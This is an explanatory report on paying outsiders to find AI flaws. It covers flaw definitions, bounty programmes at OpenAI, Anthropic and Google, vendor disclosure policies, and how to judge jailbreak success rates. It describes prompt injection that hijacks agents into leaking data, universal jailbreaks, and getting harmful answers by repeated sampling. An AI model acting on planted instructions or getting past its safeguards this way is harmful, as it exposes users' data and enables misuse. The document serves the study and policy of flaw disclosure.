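# Incentives for Finding and Disclosing AI Risks, and Whether AI Flaws Can Be Found at Scale

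## What counts as an AI flaw, and why pay outsiders to find it?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a valid flaw in its products, within a scope it publishes in advance. Large software firms have run bounties for years because outsiders find security holes that their own staff miss. Since 2018, researchers have proposed extending bounties to AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and automated agents, and to faults well outside security, such as bias or dangerous advice.

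A scheme that pays people to find AI flaws involves a developer, the company that builds the AI model or system, and a finder, the person or team inside or outside the company that discovers a flaw. Before the developer can sensibly pay the finder, the two need to roughly agree on what a flaw is, and they need a way to show that it exists, a sense of how bad it is, and something to do about it. The software industry has had about thirty years to work this out for ordinary programs, but much of it is still unresolved for AI systems.

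### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a common reporting form for AI flaws, gives the broadest current definitions. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The policy may be explicit or implicit, and the flaw need not have caused harm. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", but security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. Because security professionals usually have an adversary in mind, "vulnerability" is a convenient term for a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm.

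Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website and forbids it to give advice on doses. If the chatbot gives that advice to anyone who asks twice, that is a flaw, even when the advice is right. If it confuses two drugs with similar names, that is a hazard, because a customer may take the wrong tablets without anyone intending harm. If a stranger can get it to reveal another customer's prescriptions, that is a vulnerability. If a customer takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, that is an incident.

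Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, instead propose the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. This is wider than the definition used by CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation manages. CVE covers weaknesses whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and a hiring model that marks down women need not damage any of these. Under the wider definition, a model's behaviour is judged against the developer's own documentation, usually a "model card", which states the model's purpose and limits.

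This makes disputes easier to settle, but it also favours developers who write little down. Cattell and colleagues note that the card for one base model from Mistral, a French developer, was too sparse for a process like theirs. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by counting implicit policies, though somebody must then decide what the implicit policy was. That hardly matters for a reporting form, but it matters a lot for a scheme that pays, because finders want to know before they start whether a result will count.

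### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws in AI products are conventional security holes of a kind also found in older software. For example, one customer can open another's chat history because a server fails to check who is making the request.

A weakness in the model itself may have no faulty line of code behind it. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the text makes the agent act against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests.

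Harmful or false output is another kind of flaw, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a chatbot may invent a court ruling, or an image generator may draw every surgeon as a man.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used nearly the same division when they read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. A disclosure policy tells the public how to report flaws and what the company will do about them, whether or not it pays for reports. Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws, with 140 mentions in total. When the counts are added up by kind, vendors accepted reports in 29 of 32 mentions of system-level security failures, 40 of 58 mentions of model weaknesses, and 25 of 50 mentions of harmful output and similar product behaviour. The numbers are small, and they record what companies promise, which may differ from what they do with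 a report. They still show a pattern, with companies inviting reports less often for flaws that are less like ordinary security problems.

The boundaries between these kinds of flaw are not sharp. Cattell and colleagues point out that prompt injection may not matter in a basic chatbot but becomes serious once the chatbot can access someone's email or calendar. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-based view that goes further and ignores the mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model.

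### How a bug bounty works

The company first writes the scope, which lists the products finders may test, the flaws that count, the methods that are off limits and the reward for each level of severity. Many companies then hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the company keeps control of the scope and reward amounts, while the platform sets the entry rules, receives reports, handles disputes and processes payments.

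A finder writes a report on the flaw, normally with the steps to reproduce it. The report then goes through triage, in which someone repeats the steps, discards duplicates (only the first valid report earns money) and assigns a severity, often using a standard numerical scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Triage also routes the report to engineers who can write a fix. The company pays the finder according to severity. If the company rejects the report, the finder can appeal through the platform.

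Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes later, on agreed terms. A 90-day wait is common. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a Google team that found a flaw in ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published only when the 90 days were up.

Red teaming means testing a system for failures as an adversary would, and companies usually assign it to their own staff or to hired experts. A bounty is open to strangers and pays for results, so the company need not know in advance who has the right skill. But strangers also send worthless reports, which the company must spend time reviewing. Language models have made this problem much worse. Oyama and colleagues cite a 334 per cent rise in Bugcrowd's queue within three weeks. They also cite curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, which ended its bounty in January 2026 after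 a flood of AI-generated reports.

### Four conditions

All of this relies on four conditions: the people handling a report must be able to recognise a flaw, reproduce it, rank it against other flaws and fix it. Ordinary software meets these conditions well enough for the routine to work. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws, and those reasons match the four conditions fairly closely.

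Flaws are hard to recognise because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable even once. Deciding where a case falls between these extremes takes judgement, and seven vendors exclude certain reports because they consider the behaviour to be simply what the model does.

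AI flaws can be hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs on different tries. The developer may also have changed the model since the finder tested it, and users often cannot see which version they are getting. Testers therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have broken a safeguard. But deciding a claim for payment from a rate requires a threshold, which reports of ordinary bugs seldom need. Five vendors gave irreproducibility as a reason for exclusion.

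AI flaws are hard to rank because there are no agreed scales. Eight vendors reject flaws without enough demonstrable impact, and four exclude flaws they consider low risk. These rules are workable when impact means stolen data, but it is much less clear how to score a biased answer or compare it with a dangerous one. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues found no accepted taxonomy of AI harms, and two years later Longpre and colleagues found that reporting systems still used incompatible taxonomies.

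The last condition, fixing, may be the least familiar to a software engineer. A software patch changes some code, but repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing what it is for. Two vendors, OpenAI among them, exclude flaws that they cannot directly repair. But Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a bounty can be worth paying even when no fix is ready, because accurate documentation helps the people who use the system. That seems right for a known bias, which users can allow for, but less so for a jailbreak, where a public warning also informs attackers. Brundage and colleagues themselves ask for more care with models already in wide use.

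### Why companies search too little

When a developer discovers a flaw in its own product, engineers stop other work, a launch may slip, and the news may embarrass the company. Much of the benefit goes to others. Users avoid a harm they never hear about, and rival developers whose models share the flaw learn about it without having to search. Economists call a benefit to people outside the decision a positive externality. Companies that weigh only their own gains will do too little of the work that produces such benefits.

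Spillover between rivals is probably larger for AI than for most software, because some flaws affect many models at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordinated disclosure partly for this reason. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls incident sharing a classic collective action problem, because each developer risks its reputation by going first and cannot trust the others to follow.

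In the economic model that Oyama and colleagues use, a company running a bounty has three costs: the damage from severe bugs that attackers find before researchers do, the bounties, and the triage. Researchers and attackers race to find the same bugs, so a higher bounty draws more effort from researchers and leaves fewer bugs for attackers. But the company counts only the damage it pays for itself. If a breach would cost the company one million dollars and its users nine million, the company will budget for only its own one million.

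Companies should therefore be keenest to hear about flaws that hurt them directly, and the policies partly support this. Model extraction, which means copying a proprietary model through its public interface, is in scope in 9 of the 10 mentions that Piao and colleagues counted, and they suggest this is because the vendor's intellectual property is at stake. Hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods, is in scope in 1 of 7. But hallucinations are also hard to reproduce and rank, so we can't tell from the counts whether companies don't care about them or can't check them. This matters for policy because a larger reward would help if companies don't care, but not if they can't check.

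Outsiders face a similar shortfall. A finder who spends a month on a flaw has no right to payment from the users who benefit. Without a bounty, the finder can report the flaw for nothing, publish it, sell it or forget it. Oyama and colleagues note that underground markets pay at least as much for exploits as legitimate bounties do.

Sridhar and Ng estimated from more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne that the supply of reports responds only weakly to the size of rewards, apparently because most researchers have other motives. However, curl's maintainer conceded that even a smaller reward would deter some highly skilled people. Payment seems to be one of several incentives, along with recognition and legal safety.

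### The proposals of 2018 to 2021

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) discussed paying for AI flaws in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford. They were mainly concerned with criminals and hostile states, and they raised bounties only as a set of questions. They asked whether existing bounties would come to cover AI, whether anyone should encourage vendors to offer them, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where vendors were unwilling or unable, as with open-source machine-learning frameworks. They also asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, and whether people should presume such systems so insecure that private disclosure served no purpose.

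The 2020 proposal, with 59 authors, turned these questions into a recommendation that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". It argued that people unaffiliated with a developer had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. Journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of the work. The proposal's main novelty was to extend bounties from security exploits to bias and safety. It left several issues open, including prices, the evaluation of submissions, timely disclosure and the danger of perverse incentives, and warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance about any system.

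In July 2021, Twitter ran a trial, offering bounties to researchers who could identify biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Avin and colleagues' follow-up, published in *Science* that December, stressed that bounties do not relieve developers of the duty to search for flaws before release. It also raised the possibility that regulators might one day require the sharing of incidents. Programmes since then have varied in design, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) compares them partly by how broad their scope is and whether finders may publish what they found.

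### The policies under discussion

Company bounties, the method copied most directly from software, pay outsiders for valid reports but let the developer choose the scope and the price. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or bans for testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to commit to protecting researchers from both legal action and account termination. Reporting channels give finders a known place to report a flaw, and the best ones pass the report on to every affected developer. Whistleblower protection shields employees from retaliation for reporting risks, while a whistleblower award is money a public authority pays when an insider's report leads to enforcement. Mandatory disclosure requires developers to report certain flaws or incidents, as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does for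 serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Liability makes developers pay for harm their systems cause, so they bear some of the losses that would otherwise fall on users. Publicly funded rewards, suggested in 2018, would have a government or charity pay finders where the developer will not or cannot.

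## What do AI companies pay for today?

Twitter and OpenAI each ran a short contest with small prizes before any AI company made a public, standing offer to pay for reports of flaws in a model's behaviour.

Twitter held its 2021 image-cropping contest alongside the hacker conference DEF CON. Its researchers had already found bias in the algorithm, which chose the part of a photograph to show in a preview. Twitter published the code so that entrants could run it on their own machines, and offered $3,500 for the best entry. Bogdan Kulynych, then a graduate student in Switzerland, won by generating artificial faces, changing them a little at a time and recording which versions the algorithm favoured. These tended to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The task suited a contest because the algorithm did only one thing, everyone had the same copy, and the judges could repeat the winner's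 measurements.

OpenAI set a much looser task in its ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which followed the chatbot's release in late 2022 and asked users to submit problematic outputs. It received about 1,500 entries and gave 20 of them $500 each in credits for its paid service, or $10,000 in total. One researcher thought the contest revealed no new kind of failure. More examples of a known failure are still somewhat useful, because engineers can train a filter on them. But each example is worth too little for a company to reasonably pay for it, like a report of a single missed spam email.

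### From contests to standing offers

OpenAI opened an ordinary security bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. OpenAI excluded the model's own behaviour from the scheme and directed reports about it to a separate form. It explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

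Google (2023) published different criteria that October for reports about its AI products. It excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. Under these criteria, the finder has to show what the AI product adds to the danger.

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. This slightly overstated the case, because Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding model safety problems. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a further round with a maximum of $25,000.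 The company now runs a continuous programme with a higher reward, under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI bugs in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google employees conceded that the scope of the earlier AI rewards had not always been clear and that researchers were confused about how the company handled AI abuse.

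On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement did not list reward amounts, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500. In July, OpenAI turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a continuing private programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). In November, it raised the rewards for ordinary security flaws, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

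| Programme | What it covers | Main exclusions | Who may join | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other products | Safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities | The public | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agents that attackers hijack or that take harmful actions; leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information; evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | The public | $7,500, according to Quinn (March 2026) |
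| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset biosafety challenge | Other jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 (July 2026) |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Novel universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to preset biological questions | Ordinary security flaws; narrow jailbreaks | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | $35,000 (March 2026) |
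| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or abuse AI products in certain other ways | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, copyright problems and inappropriate content | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (October 2025) |

### Public programmes need a victim, private ones a test

Google's and OpenAI's public AI programmes mainly reward reports of flaws that could harm someone other than the tester. Google's most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. OpenAI's leading example is text from an attacker that takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak that person's information. The attack must work at least half the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI also requires that the flaw let an attacker cause material harm and that there be a clear set of steps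 to address it. OpenAI told researchers that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

These conditions favor AI flaws that closely resemble software bugs. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy. But the company decides those cases one by one, so a researcher cannot know beforehand whether the work will pay.

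A jailbreak in an ordinary chat usually has no victim in this sense, because the person who breaks the safeguard also receives the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their large jailbreak rewards for biology, where a successful attack might help someone hurt many people. Both companies set the test in advance. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the model with its current safeguards, then pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success.

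With a preset test, finders know what counts, which is much better than an open invitation to report "safety issues". But these tests cover a narrow range of problems. A researcher who gets a chatbot to help someone stalk a former partner would have no clear claim under any of the five programmes in the table. Both biology programmes also require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, but it did not name a reward in its announcement. Its public security bounty covers infrastructure and code. The May 2026 policy for that bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks finders to report by email instead.

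Under two smaller rules in the security policy, payment can depend on the remedy as well as the flaw. If Anthropic responds to a report only by documenting the risk, the finder may receive $100. Anthropic also warns that, while it works on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. This makes sense for engineering, since one fix may remove dozens of bugs, but it may seem unfair to a finder who spent a week on one of them.

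### How the companies set their prices

OpenAI's figure of $172,000 is its highest base reward multiplied by three bonuses. The base reward goes up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. The highest loyalty tier must multiply the reward by another 1.15, because $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 equals the published total of $171,925.

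Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI gave that total as an example and had not paid it to anyone. In another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The finder would have received $6,500 under the old terms and could now receive $51,577, the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses.

Even before November, finders could receive far less than the maximum reward. OpenAI had raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, but Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. In November, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings also more than quadrupled on average, which probably matters more to most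 finders than the record maximum.

Google's payments depend partly on which product has the flaw. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gmail, and $15,000 for a similar attack in a standard product. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others. A denial-of-service flaw can earn as little as $500, according to NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs*.

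Google also no longer requires researchers to work out whether an AI flaw counts as a security or an abuse issue, which used to have separate reward tables. A single panel now reviews every report and pays the highest amount available under either category, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

### What 264 vendors promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unusual. To see what the rest of the industry does, Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine AI-related categories. They searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendor's website and in the standard file where many websites list a security contact, and collected 168 documents. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI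 and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then classified the rest. The team also used web archives to trace changes to the policies up to August 2025.

They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36 per cent of the sample. Another 21 vendors offered only a contact address. About 16 per cent had a fuller disclosure policy but did not pay for reports, and 40 per cent ran a bounty. Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, had policies that mentioned AI risks, though about half of the companies that supply the models did. This leaves a gap further down the supply chain, where a company that builds an application on another firm's model may receive a report that only the other firm can act on.

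Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation, and eight offer an unpaid side channel.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These vendors accept security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
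- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these vendors explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel for any kind of report.

The labels can mislead. A vendor with no security contact may be a young company that has not yet appointed one, rather than a company that has decided not to accept reports of AI flaws. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had such a policy, yet it had repaired a prompt-injection flaw that let an attacker run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their submission forms, so a finder can file an AI report even when the vendor's policy does not say whether it will be accepted.

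Some of the profiles are already out of date. Piao and colleagues counted OpenAI among the eight vendors with an unpaid side channel, which was correct until OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty. They also had no access to private bounties, through which companies pay for some AI flaws.

Acceptance varies even more between individual flaws than between the totals given earlier. Vendors put jailbreaks in scope in only 3 of 11 mentions, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection, 10 of 22 for harmful or insecure output, and all 9 for unauthorised access to data. Prompt injection may be accepted more often than jailbreaks because it often ends in a data leak or an unauthorised action, which security teams already know how to judge. The counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, some of which are inconsistent (the acceptance rate for hallucinations is given as both 17 and 14 per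 cent, for example).

The flaws that companies invite people to report also differ from the ones that make the news. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies on media coverage and public submissions, so it probably contains too many failures that make a good story and too few that companies fixed quietly. Even so, this bias would have to be very large to explain the gap.

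### The reasons for saying no

Piao and colleagues also quote vendors on the exclusions described earlier, and the wording ranges from technical objections to plain business judgement:

| Reason | Vendor | In the vendor's words |
|---|---|---|
| The model is behaving as expected | Skyscanner | "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| The effect is too small to show | Asana | "no measurable security impact" |
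| Staff cannot repeat the result | Meta | "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| The vendor accepts the risk | GitHub | "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" |
| No direct repair exists | OpenAI | "cannot be fixed directly" |

Google rejects jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating the problem "may be completely infeasible". The first argument works when the user is the only person at risk, such as when someone tricks a chatbot into insulting them, but is weak when the user wants the answer in order to hurt somebody else, which is the case the biology bounties address.

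The argument about feasibility is limited, because a company that cannot prevent every jailbreak may still want to hear about the most general ones and those that are easiest to carry out, so that it can block them first. Anthropic's decision to pay only for universal jailbreaks fits this reasoning.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use the line "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" to introduce a programme that accepts reports of abuse risks. Google means that a useful feature should often stay switched on, with protections that stop people from exploiting it on a large scale. Piao and colleagues instead cite the line as the kind of reasoning vendors use to exclude harmful content. The same observation can support either a refusal to pay or a different kind of bounty, depending on whether the company counts a partial protection as a fix.

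Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly price them like ordinary ones. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties for AI vulnerabilities with public reward information, and 20 of these used the same price scale as for ordinary vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because the vendor regarded its AI products as core assets, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary vulnerability. OpenAI's current prices fit this pattern. It offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, which is more than the $30,000 base for a critical security flaw but less than the $100,000 for an exceptional one.

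These prices suggest that companies see some value in learning about AI flaws. Eligibility is a larger obstacle for finders than price. A high price for prompt injection doesn't help someone who finds a flaw classed as harmful output, a category for which more than half of the mentions in Piao and colleagues' count were exclusions.

### How much money reaches finders

Google's AI payments are still small compared with the rest of its bounty spending. NDTV reports that the company had paid AI researchers $430,000 over two years under its earlier schemes, and that it paid nearly $12 million for security reports of all kinds in 2024. The AI payments averaged about $215,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of the 2024 total. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts total payments for 2025 at over $17 million. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026)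 reports that the top Android reward is now $1.5 million. That is fifty times the top reward in the AI programme.

Much of Google's AI reward money may also have gone to a small group. Cyber Security News reports that an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and $400,000 in rewards, or a little under $6,000 per report. The published figures don't show whether Google's two-year total of $430,000 includes that event. If it does, finders earned only $30,000 in the rest of the two years. Either way, a few dozen invited specialists earned about as much at one event as Google reported for two years of AI rewards.

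Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025 paid even fewer people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $162 per participant, so anyone who joined only for the money had a small chance of being paid. Most participants probably had other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation, which fits the earlier evidence that higher rewards bring in only slightly more reports.

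OpenAI's figures show the sharpest contrast between security and safety. By March 2026, about three years after it opened, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 reports, or nearly 12 a month. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. That was also the minimum payment, so nobody can have received more during those months.

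The count of six rewards comes from the post, and no statement from OpenAI confirms them. The post also says the programme started in July 2025, but OpenAI's announcement dates the public launch to 25 March 2026. A private version may have existed earlier, but the announcement does not mention one.

The rate of rewards depends heavily on when the safety programme began. The post gives the biology bounty's old reward of $25,000, so it presumably predates the increase on 9 July 2026. If the programme began in March, the six rewards came within about three and a half months, a rate of nearly two a month or more. If it began the previous July, the rate was probably closer to one every two months. Both rates are well below the security bounty's average, but if the programme was less than four months old, we can conclude very little from its rate.

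The post offers three explanations for the low number. OpenAI's systems may already be fairly robust, which its author considers most likely. Too few people may know about the programme. Or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money, though the post gives no evidence for this suspicion.

The published terms suggest two more possible reasons for the small number of rewards. First, the scope excludes jailbreaks, which many people already look for and post online for fun, and it accepts agent hijacks only if they work at least half the time. A programme with those limits would produce few rewards even if the underlying model had many flaws. Second, OpenAI says it may move reports between its safety and security programmes, so some of the more serious discoveries about agents could be counted in the security total.

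I would put more weight on the narrow scope than on robustness, because only the scope is visible in the rules. But an outsider can't distinguish between these explanations from the number of rewards alone. They would also need to know how many people tested the products, how many reports they sent, and why OpenAI rejected the ones it did not pay for. The post criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its accepted and rejected cases, and that criticism seems fair.

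## How can anyone tell that a reported flaw is real and serious?

Someone checking an ordinary bug report can usually repeat the finder's steps once and see whether the bug appears. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input may get nine refusals and then a dangerous answer. One transcript shows that a failure can happen, but to decide whether it matters, the developer also needs to know how often it happens and how much harm it could cause.

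### How often does it have to fail?

If an input makes a model fail on 1 per cent of attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one failure. But OpenAI rewards an attack that hijacks someone's agent only if it works at least 50 per cent of the time, so an attack that works 1 per cent of the time would not qualify.

| Failure rate per attempt | Chance that 10 attempts all look clean | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts | Meets the 50 per cent rule? |
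|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | Yes |
| 10% | 35% | over 99.9% | No |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | No |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% | No |

Clean results are just as easy to misread. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 300 attempts will produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. So after 300 clean attempts, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

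These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure. Real attempts may differ. For example, an agent might fail every time for users who have connected a calendar and never for anyone else. An average failure rate of 1 per cent would then hide the fact that the agent always fails for a small group of users.

The main argument for OpenAI's rule is that it limits the work of checking reports. Someone who tests a reported flaw ten times will almost certainly see it if it occurs 50 per cent of the time, but has a 90 per cent chance of missing it if it occurs 1 per cent of the time. Confirming the rarer flaw could take hundreds of attempts, and the company would have to put similar effort into every false report that resembled it.

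The rule also screens out flukes. A finder who tries a thousand different inputs once each may see one strange answer by chance. In that case, the reported input was no more likely than the others to produce a strange answer, and repeating it will probably not produce another.

An attacker, however, may need only one success. If text planted in an email hijacks an agent 1 per cent of the time, sending it to 10,000 people whose agents read their inboxes would hijack about 100 agents. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent 50 plainly worded requests to a small Llama 2 model from Meta, and none succeeded on a single try. When they collected 100 answers to each request, an automated judge that looked for specific and convincing answers found at least one success for half of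 the requests. A manual check, which they call informal, found at least one for about 42 per cent.

The 50 per cent rule therefore seems better for deciding which reports to check first than for deciding which flaws are dangerous. A better threshold would depend on how many tries an attacker gets. A hijack that works 1 per cent of the time from a popular web page could be worse than one that works 60 per cent of the time but needs separate preparation for each victim. OpenAI sets no minimum rate for other harmful actions by its agents and instead asks for "plausible and material harm".

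OpenAI's published rule also doesn't specify the number of attempts, so when a hijack's true success rate is near the threshold, a finder can qualify or miss out by luck in a small test. For example, a hijack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of working in at least five of ten attempts, but only about a 3 per cent chance of working in at least fifty of a hundred.

### When can two success rates be compared?

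Researchers also use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial, which is used to estimate how patients in general would fare. An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability that nobody can observe directly.

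They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities at all. A doctor, for example, would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each test must measure the probability it is supposed to measure. To check either condition, a researcher has to specify what counts as a success, what range of harmful requests the test represents, and what an attacker is allowed to do.

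One worked case concerns a report by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, and judged success by that response alone. For the established method, they generated one response per request.

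A method that works on only 1 per cent of tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time, so the gap between 89 and 31 per cent could come largely from the number of tries. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 tries as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the experiment with different generation settings, because Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings made the models easier to break. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20 per cent under almost all the settings. But when the settings made the answers more varied, more requests had a small chance of success, so taking the best of 49 responses produced a much higher success rate.

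They then sent 160 plain requests from an earlier study to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each, and got at least one success for 83 per cent of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88 per cent on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two experiments used slightly different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest a simple check for a bounty. Anyone who claims a new jailbreak should show that it works better than sending the plain request the same number of times.

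Those 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity, because many of them are not harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's policy on political activities and found that one clearly would, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Answering the harmless ones may be correct behaviour, so the 83 per cent figure overstates the danger.

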